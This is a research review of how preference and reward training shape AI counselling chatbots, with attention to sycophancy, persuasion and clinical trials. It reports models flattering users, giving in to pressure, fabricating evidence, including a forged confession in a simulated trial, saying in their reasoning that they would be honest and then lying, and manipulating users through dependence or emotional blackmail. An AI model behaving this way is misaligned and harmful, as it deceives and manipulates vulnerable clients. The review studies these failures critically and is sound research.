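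The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, including those to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift. This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The model was trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, not DPO.

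A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and its results on the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. Users' approval, which had already helped to train the model, therefore also helped to justify its release.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies people come to regret, but it would not help with a client who stays satisfied for months while still drinking.

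*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict their ratings favoured flattery. Users also tended to skip rating clarifying questions and wait for a concrete answer, which led the model to favour long answers over questions. The developers decided that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct training reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking sampled replies. For a counsellor, the bias against questions might do as much damage as the flattery. Motivational interviewing depends on asking an open question and waiting, and a client who is thinking hard about the answer may not rate the question.

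### Sycophancy without approval labels

Developers can also produce sycophancy without asking users for their opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five models on warmly worded replies using only SFT, also tested what happened when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals on such questions. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 on the plain questions. (The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on the plain questions was below that range.)

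Users' sadness had a strong effect even when they expressed no false belief, with a gap of 11.9 points. Sad users with mistaken ideas are common in counselling. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often, so routine testing would have missed this problem too.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found another route to sycophancy, this time in OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained with SFT and then DPO. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

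The sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the replies, not from preference labels that rewarded agreement. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred reply just 10.6% of the time. But in about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones, and here that included a tendency to give in that no single pair visibly showed. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels reversed, the model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

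KTO, IPO and several other preference methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not help, because the tendency was spread thinly across the dataset.

DPO does not always make a model more sycophantic. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after DPO on pairs that came from a varied pool of models and were judged by a GPT model. Blank and colleagues advise developers to take preferred and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. On-policy pairs should do this automatically, since one model writes both replies. A developer who pairs a strong model's good replies with a weak model's bad ones runs a greater risk of making the counsellor sycophantic.

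The rise from 12% to 32% may not mean that the model became more deferential. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that such figures combine the influence of a user's claim with the model's confidence in its answer beforehand, and that training after the initial stage mostly changes that confidence. The client gets a wrong answer in either case, but the distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a model that is unsure rather than deferential needs better knowledge.

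### Can a model be firm without being cold?

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested the obvious remedy, telling the model to put accuracy first, on eight recent models. A simulated user sent five messages, adapting each one to the model's replies and often pressing for agreement. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from whether the model accurately acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances and respected their choices. For example, if a user insists that the earth is flat and adds that their friends have just humiliated them over it, the model should say that the earth is round and take the humiliation seriously.

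With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the test conversations. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. Almost all the failures came after the first reply, as the user kept pushing, which casts some doubt on the single-reply tests used in most of the counselling studies.

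The factual instructions cut sycophancy sharply in every model, but failures of acknowledgement rose. The researchers then wrote balanced instructions, which kept the rules about holding a position and added guidance on recognising what the user had shared. The table shows how often two of the models failed on each measure.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, acknowledgement | GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra, acknowledgement |
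|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Factual | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

In the new failures, the models mostly ignored what the user felt or misdescribed it. Pulipaka and colleagues call this a "paternalism trap", but it is closer to coldness, because the models hardly ever overrode a user's choices. The factual instructions asked for a neutral tone, which was probably part of the cause. It cannot be the whole cause, because instructions that explicitly allowed warmth still increased the failures in two of four models on a smaller set of scenarios.

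The balanced instructions look like the best choice for a counsellor, even though they leave more sycophancy than the factual ones. But the researchers tuned them to their own scoring rules, so they could do less well elsewhere. The researchers' separate scores would also suit motivational interviewing, where a reflection is meant to show understanding without agreement. A single score for sycophancy might penalise the reflection, while a single score for empathy might reward agreement such as "good point".

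### Pairs that reward firmness and openness

DPO can also train a model to hold its position, but the effect depends on what else the preference pairs reward. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and about safety. Three messages then argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. Both sets of messages used the same techniques, such as citing evidence, quoting experts or appealing to emotion.

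The researchers then used DPO to train two versions, one on pairs that rewarded only resisting the misleading messages and the other on pairs that also rewarded accepting valid corrections. The table shows how often each version changed its answer after three messages.

| Version | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: accepted a correction |
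|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Told to be cautious and critical | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| DPO, resisting only | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| DPO, resisting and accepting | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

The resist-only model became almost impossible to correct on safety questions. A counsellor this resistant to correction would be unsuitable for motivational interviewing, which relies on clients being able to say that a reflection was wrong. The model trained on both kinds of pair stayed nearly as open to correction on safety questions as the original and abandoned far fewer correct answers.

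On knowledge questions the same training helped much less, and the model still gave up about three quarters of its right answers. This may be because good and bad messages used the same techniques, so the model had to tell them apart mainly by knowing the right answer. DPO could teach the model to trust what it knew, but it could add little knowledge, and before training the model answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 72% of the safety questions.

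This is a problem for counselling, where there is often no known correct answer. A client who says that a treatment plan won't work may be voicing ordinary ambivalence, or may know something about their life that the counsellor doesn't. Labellers could write pairs for both cases, some where the counsellor is right to change the plan and others where the counsellor is right to stay with the subject. Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, so it remains an open question whether a model could learn the difference from such pairs.

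### Do people change their minds when a chatbot flatters them?

Approval labels would be easier to defend if the conversations people liked were also the ones that changed them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied this with 616 adults in *The AI's Poker Face*. Most of the participants spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their thoughts without talking to the model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to hold one view, hold the opposite view, or receive no instruction about which side to take.

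Opinions moved in all three conversation groups. On an 11-point scale, people moved 0.96 points further than the control group towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite view. Without an assigned view, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

An AI judge found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of the conversations, using a broad definition that included softening disagreement until the user's view went effectively unchallenged. People in the sycophantic conversations felt better and thought the model agreed with them more. But their opinions changed no more or less than other people's, once the researchers allowed for their group and starting opinion.

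That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only about 40 conversations were free of sycophancy, so the margin of error includes effects of about half a point in either direction. The researchers also observed sycophancy instead of assigning it at random, so users who were pleasant to talk to may have received more of it. The conversations were about a political opinion, and the result may not apply to counselling someone about their drinking.

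The link with enjoyment is still useful because researchers have rarely asked how sycophancy feels to the person receiving it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the measures they reviewed covered this. People in Frantzi and colleagues' sycophantic conversations also rated the model as more persuasive, although the study found no sign that it had persuaded them more. A counselling service that asks clients whether a session helped them change could easily be misled in the same way.

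## Does training a model to change minds make it fabricate and coerce?

In simulations, small models rewarded only for changing a listener's mind invented far more evidence and more often told the listener what to conclude. In conversations with real people, a milder form of optimisation made models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. None of these experiments trained a counselling model with DPO, but ranking replies by how much they motivate a client would reward much the same thing.

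### A prosecutor and a stubborn juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a persuasion game from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor, who receives a fixed list of evidence from the case and argues for conviction over three rounds. After each round, a second model playing the juror gives the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and has instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

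The fixed list makes fabrication easier to detect than in an open debate, where a checker has to find out whether each claim is true. If the prosecutor cites a witness, document or date that is not in the case file, the model has made it up.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. They used GRPO, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more probable, with this reward:

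$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, $\mu_3$ is that belief after the third round, and $r_f$ is a score for using the required format. The prosecutor's instructions include "Be honest about what you present", but the reward does not depend on honesty.

Over 100 training steps, the average belief shift with the stubborn juror rose to 0.86 for both models, although the smaller one had started at 0.49 and the larger at 0.37. A shift of 0.86 would take a juror from 10% sure of guilt to about 96% sure. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. After training, Qwen3-4B fabricated something in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one.

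In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B began mostly with real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror's belief rose to 0.45. The juror objected that nobody had confessed or seen the theft. In the next round, the model invented a note in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trial was held no later than 1913.

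The model had invented what the juror said was missing. Counselling clients also explain what would change their minds. If the beer drinker says that nobody his age gets ill from drinking, a model trained in this way could use that objection to choose which statistic to make up.

### Does the habit spread beyond the courtroom?

Prosecutors are supposed to argue one side, so a counsellor might be less prone to this. Wei and colleagues therefore tested the same models, without further training, in two other roles. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. In the other, which is closer to counselling, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that improve their energy. The nutritionist works from up to five facts, such as that regular exercise boosts energy and that herbal tea does not.

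Both models made substantially more fabricated claims in these settings after the courtroom training, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. The nutrition test is small, however, with 28 scenarios that combine the same five facts. The researchers also used the same auditing method as in the trials, which looks for specific claims missing from the list, so some of the "fabrications" could be true statements about nutrition that the list left out.

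In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they optimised models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the largest may have started from a low base. As in the courtroom, explicit instructions to stay truthful did not prevent the deception.

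### What counts as coercion?

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies, 31 of them acceptable ("aligned") and 11 unacceptable ("misaligned"). Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. False information means making up evidence, while misrepresentation means changing the content of real evidence. The other seven are coercive and include threats, social punishment, making someone dependent and impersonating an authority.

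Training increased false information, misrepresentation and "belief coercion" the most. Belief coercion means dictating what the listener should believe, as when the prosecutor said the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%. This is pushy but hardly coercion in the everyday sense, and real prosecutors routinely ask for a conviction. A counsellor who told clients what to conclude would break with motivational interviewing, but would not necessarily be manipulating them.

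The list of acceptable strategies is more permissive than El-Sayed and colleagues' account of manipulation. It includes time pressure, creating a sense of shortage, appeals to guilt or fear, and priming, which uses small cues to influence people, often without their awareness. Several of these exploit cognitive biases. A counsellor could avoid all 11 forbidden strategies and still manipulate a client by making them feel guilty about their children.

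The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, far less than the number of fabrications, which more than quadrupled. The models mainly lied more often, rather than finding many new ways to mislead.

### Why inventing evidence pays

The model earns 0.7 for moving the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.8, whether it quotes the constable accurately or forges a confession. To see which strategies this reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played under a wide range of instructions, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Logical argument was also associated with higher belief, as was anchoring, which uses an early piece of information as a reference point.

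Honest persuasion could therefore earn a high reward too. But the true evidence in a case is limited, and the model can invent a confession that is more damning than any of it. Training reinforces whichever successful approach the model happens to find, and fabrication is an easy one to discover.

The game probably exaggerates the advantage of lying, because the juror is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. A human juror might have questioned the surveillance video. A client falls somewhere between the two, since people tend to trust a counsellor's statistics but can sometimes tell when one doesn't fit their own experience.

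### Lies or mistakes?

A model can make a false claim because it has lost track of the evidence, not because it is being deceitful. To tell mistakes from deceit, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. Sometimes they showed it only the evidence and the claim. At other times they returned it to the trial just before it had made the claim, and had the judge demand a truthful answer.

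When shown the same fabrications, models from later in training accepted more of them as true, even though the fabrications they produced themselves were more blatant and easier for any one version of the model to recognise. Error rates were also higher inside the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication is sometimes an error (a hallucination) rather than deliberate deception.

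The answers given outside the trial support this, because there was no juror to win over and so no obvious reason to lie. The answers given during the trial are weaker evidence, because a model that had learned to say whatever secures a conviction might tell the judge its claim was true only to secure one.

The distinction could affect the remedy. If the model fabricates by mistake, teaching it to recognise fabrications ought to help.

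### What reduced the fabrication?

Wei and colleagues added a training signal for telling real evidence from fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this, but they used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Penalising those strategies reduced their use but did not make the models better at recognising fabrications. The ability to recognise false claims evidently does little to stop a model from making them when the reward still favours them.

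The other remedies were instructions, SFT and penalties. The instructions defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. For SFT, the researchers used 614 games in which an AI judge had found no misaligned strategy. The prosecutor in these games was either the model itself or a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini. For each misaligned strategy the AI judge found in a game, the penalty subtracted 0.3 from the reward. The table gives the reported changes for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

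| Remedy | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, before belief training | −6% / −14% | – |
| Instructions and SFT on own clean games, before belief training | −19% / −27% | – |
| Instructions and SFT on GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, before belief training | −45% / −16% | – |
| Instructions, then belief training with penalties | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Instructions and SFT on GPT-5.4-mini's games, then belief training with penalties | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

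The benefits of SFT faded once the models trained on belief alone. They quickly went back to the forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less than the rest. In one game, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid false claims, then invented a threatening letter and gave it a date. A developer using the two-stage pipeline may therefore teach a counsellor honest habits through SFT and then lose them in a second stage that rewards something else.

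The effects of the penalties lasted better because the penalties changed the reward itself, but they also limited persuasion. Training on belief alone had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Combining penalties with instructions and demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best compromise, comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The size and form of the penalty may explain why some fabrication persisted. Suppose the true evidence would leave the juror's belief at 0.4, while a false confession would raise it to 0.9. The lie adds 0.5 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2. The penalty applies only once per strategy, so further lies in the same game do not increase it. A penalty above 0.9, the most that a stubborn juror's belief can rise, would make every detected lie lower the reward overall.

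Penalties also reduced coercion more than distortion. For a counsellor the reverse would be better, because the model could lose its pushy tone but keep some of its false claims, which a MITI rater can easily miss.

The measured reductions may be somewhat too large, because one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, supplied the penalties and audited the results. A prosecutor could have learned to avoid what this auditor flagged rather than to stop misleading people. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, some of them from models trained with penalties, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. They saw the verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The pattern of results still held when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror.

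### What happened when the listeners were people?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of this problem in people, with three experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, usually discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

The reward model described earlier was the method that worked. It picked the most promising of several draft replies at every turn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to make it, and in the last experiment it chose from 20 drafts instead of 12. It selects replies for the same result that an outcome label rewards, although this is neither DPO nor reinforcement learning.

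Hackenburg and colleagues report that training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. The 51% seems to refer to the small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which shifted people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale with a reward model and about 6 points without one.

They then used GPT-4o with web search to check all 466,769 factual claims the models made. Its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. SFT on persuasive conversations raised the share by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive.

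Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version also shifted people's views 3.5 points further than an August 2024 version of the same model, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would persuade most, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, an increase that happens to be close to the one in Wei and colleagues' simulated trials. The effects of such claims could last, since participants in the first experiment retained between 36% and 42% of their change in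 opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o.

### Were people persuaded by the false claims?

Making a claim false probably doesn't make it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than when told simply to use facts, but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The amount of information seems to have persuaded people, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. A model that keeps adding claims may make more false ones because it runs out of things it knows well.

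This differs from the courtroom, where false information was associated with larger shifts in belief. The likely reason is that the prosecutor had a short list of evidence and could add to it only by making things up, whereas a model discussing politics has a vast supply of true facts. Counselling could resemble either situation, because a model has plenty of accurate facts about alcohol but few about a particular client's liver, marriage or chances of stopping.

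The study also suggests that if developers ranked replies by immediate change in belief, they might train a counsellor to listen less and recite more facts, a problem that a fact-checker would miss. One set of instructions told models to use deep canvassing, which means asking about a person's views and listening before offering arguments. Of the eight approaches, this is the closest to motivational interviewing, and it persuaded people significantly less than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This result may not apply to clients who are ambivalent about their own drinking, because motivational interviewing is meant for people who already have their own reasons to change.

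### Measuring manipulation over several turns

Counting false claims misses manipulation that builds gradually through flattery, dependence or fear. Yue and colleagues tried to measure this with CogManip, the test of 15 manipulation strategies introduced in the first section. In each four-turn conversation, GPT-4o plays the user, and the tested model writes private notes on its strategy before every reply. GPT-4o later acts as the judge, reading the notes and replies to score each manipulation strategy from 0 to 10 and estimate how well the user kept their independent judgement.

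The strategies of giving vague answers and shifting blame onto the user came early, fabrication and false authority came mostly in the middle, and dependence and emotional blackmail came mainly towards the end. Tests of single replies would miss much of this pattern. Fabrication was rare, averaging less than 1 out of 10, but each extra point was associated with a comparatively large loss of independent judgement.

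The operator's instructions also changed DeepSeek-V3.2's scores. When Yue and colleagues told the model to prioritise objectivity and the user's autonomy, its score for creating dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Both scores rose when they told it to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking. GPT-5.4's effect on the user hardly changed under either instruction.

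There are reasons besides CogManip's hidden goals to treat its scores with caution. The tested model also receives a description of the user's weaknesses, and the simulated user has instructions to waver 30–60% of the time when the model targets them. The judge is told not to give zeros lightly and that even one extra empathetic sentence can count as manipulation, so a good counsellor could score badly. Human and AI scores correlated at only 0.46, even after the researchers adjusted for how strict each annotator was. Wei and colleagues' count of invented evidence is narrower but more trustworthy, because a second person can check it against the file.

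### Would DPO create the same incentive?

Wei and colleagues used GRPO, but the choice of algorithm probably matters less than what it rewards. Suppose a simulated client rates their readiness to cut down on drinking at 4 out of 10. An accurate reflection raises the rating to 6, and an invented statistic about liver disease raises it to 7. A developer who ranks replies by how much they raise the rating will mark the invented statistic as preferred, and DPO will make similar replies more likely.

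A model might pick up the habit of fabricating more slowly under DPO than under GRPO. In GRPO, the model keeps producing new attempts during training, so a fabrication that works once can become more common and more elaborate. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, and if the SFT model seldom fabricates, few of the preferred replies will contain fabrications. Iterative DPO would lose this protection because developers collect new replies from the model after each round.

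Quality labels such as ChatThero's create a weaker incentive, though they still need an explicit criterion for honesty.

Recent work on training persuaders has moved closer to the risky design. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model after each turn for changes in a simulated listener's private answers to three questions, including whether the listener felt more open to the proposal. Some scenarios concerned healthcare. With this reward, 52.5% of the simulated listeners fully accepted the proposal, compared with 35.8% when the reward came only at the end of the conversation.

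The trained model opened about 80% of its conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, which looks like good counselling. But none of the three questions was about whether the listener felt pressured, and the listener's instructions allowed "concrete evidence" to resolve a concern even though the listener could not check it. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about pressure, but did not use one in their experiments, and it would not detect a pleasant lie. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also trained models on a listener's change of stance, and measured how far the listener moved but not whether the messages were true.

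No one has yet run the experiment that would settle the question for counselling. Researchers would train two copies of one SFT model with DPO, one on pairs ranked by changed motivation and the other on pairs ranked by quality, and count the false claims each makes to clients. Dalmiere and colleagues came close by using outcome labels with IPO, but found no detectable gain in persuasion over SFT. Wei and colleagues tested their models only on simulated listeners, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, so it is also unknown whether people would believe the models' false claims or whether much stronger models would behave the same way.

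Developers could borrow the fixed list of evidence for such a test. They would give the counsellor a sheet of checked facts about alcohol and a record of what the client has said, and treat any other specific claim as unsupported until verified. The same sheet could help with labelling. DPO uses only the order of two replies, so labellers could always prefer an honest reply to a dishonest one, even if the dishonest one motivated the client more, and compare outcomes only when both replies were honest. Under this rule, no gain in motivation could outweigh a detected lie, whereas a large enough gain could outweigh a penalty of 0.3.

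## Have the gains been shown with real clients?

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have had real clients talk to an AI counsellor trained with DPO. ChatThero's clients were simulated. Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed real patients but did not measure whether their model helped anyone. In *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 counselling systems from studies published up to May 2025. They list RLHF, an older method related to DPO, for three of the systems, and found no registered randomised trial of any of the 20. Their review is incomplete, since it omits Therabot, whose trial results were published in March 2025.

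### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, describe a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 American adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

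Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in a third group. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks.

These percentages measure change from users' earlier scores. Some people on a waiting list get better too, so Therabot's own effect on depression was probably smaller than 51%. A waiting list also doesn't control for daily attention or the hope that comes with a new treatment. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that such poorly matched comparisons can bias the results, and Heinz and colleagues call for a trial against an active alternative.

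In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Therabot's lead developer, Nick Jacobson, told Hepburn that his team fine-tuned two open models, Falcon and Llama 2, on data from experts. This is SFT, and he mentions no preference stage, so the trial supports at most the first half of the two-stage pipeline. That support is indirect, because no group used the same models with only a prompt. But if a chatbot built with SFT can do this well, a developer who adds DPO needs to show that clients do better still.

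The team also monitored every message in near real time. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team, and its safety record is weak evidence of how safe the chatbot would be without one. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

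### Does special training help at all?

Comparing two chatbots is a better way to find out what training adds. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

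With about 60 people in each group, this trial could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a useful advantage for the therapy chatbot. OpenAI also gives ChatGPT general preference training, so it isn't an untrained baseline. Even so, a developer can't assume that a specialised counsellor will help people more than a general assistant they already have.

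Ash, a commercial app, may be the closest thing to a preference-trained counsellor that researchers have studied with real users. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, describe training on therapy transcripts, then SFT on clinicians' annotations. Slingshot, which makes Ash, says that reinforcement learning follows. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to use preferences, and the study did not compare versions of Ash with and without it.

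Hull and colleagues followed 305 users for ten weeks. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, but the researchers classed 48% of users as non-responders. The study had no control group, and people often look for help when they feel worst and would improve somewhat anyway. The sample also left out anyone who did not complete at least one follow-up. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot.

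The safety results are encouraging but limited. Ash's filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that the app had directed all of these users to suitable help. A check of 1,200 other sessions found no missed crises, which is compatible with about one miss per 400 sessions. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or a severe alcohol or drug problem.

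Users who reported a stronger alliance with Ash after two weeks (more trust and agreement about goals) had improved more by week six. But alliance explained only about 9% of the variation in depression scores, so a developer who used clients' warmth towards a chatbot as a training label would be rewarding a weak sign of recovery.

Larger and longer studies are possible. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (2026), Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez ran a randomised trial of an AI-powered app among 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress. Over six months, access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm.

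### Smoking and drinking

None of these studies shows whether a chatbot can help the beer drinker. Jacobson told Hepburn that trials of Therabot for substance use disorders were under way. For now, the closest evidence on changing habits comes from smokers.

*Chatting your way to quitting* followed smokers who used a chatbot to try to quit. At follow-up, 37.3% had not smoked in the previous seven days, but only half as many (18.6%) met the stricter measure of continuous abstinence. The chatbot's developers call for randomised trials, which would show how many smokers would have quit without it.

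Other studies are further from answering the question. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) added a chatbot to a text-message programme for 23 smokers and surveyed them after four weeks. The study tested whether the chatbot was practical and acceptable, and was too small to show whether it helped people quit. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the four years of development that preceded a randomised trial of a chatbot called QuitBot.

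*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) has the most relevant design. It compared motivational interviewing with confrontational counselling, the same contrast that Chen and colleagues built into their preference pairs. A similar trial could test whether training a model away from confrontation helps smokers as well as raising its replies' scores.

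### When psychiatrists play the patients

The best test of a training stage so far used people playing patients rather than real patients. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview. They used GRPO with simulated patients, and an AI judge's scores served as the reward. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each talking to the trained model and the original without knowing which was which. Both models had the same instructions.

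Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts and gave the trained model the higher score in 76.7% of the scenarios. It improved significantly on 17 of 18 clinical skills, but not on fostering the relationship with the patient, which is among the most important for a counsellor. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original, and its largest gains were in taking a medical history. Prompting the original model to keep asking questions might have closed part of the gap.

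Schmidgall and colleagues repeated the comparison with patients simulated by a model. On the AI judge's scale from 0 to 1, training raised the score by 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients and by 0.34 when a model did, so the gain looked about 60% larger with simulated patients. The trained model's interviews lasted 60 turns with the psychiatrists but only 16 with the simulated patients, perhaps because the simulated patients gave up information more readily.

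The simulation got the direction of the effect right. It was much worse at identifying the cases in which training helped most, since the gains in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.14. A developer who used simulated patients to find a counsellor's weaknesses could therefore fix the wrong ones. The problem may be worse for ChatThero, because its main outcome was the simulated client's motivation.

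### Why models make easy clients

Simulated clients tend to be too cooperative. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes them as unusually open, receptive and emotionally steady. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and more neatly than people playing the same role. This led counsellors to spend more of the session reflecting facts. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that cooperative clients inflate counsellors' scores, because even shallow empathy seems to work on them.

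*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) argues that general models struggle to sound hopeless, even with a careful prompt, because developers train them to be positive, supportive and safe. The models also give long, polished answers that explain everything at once, whereas a depressed client might say only a few words.

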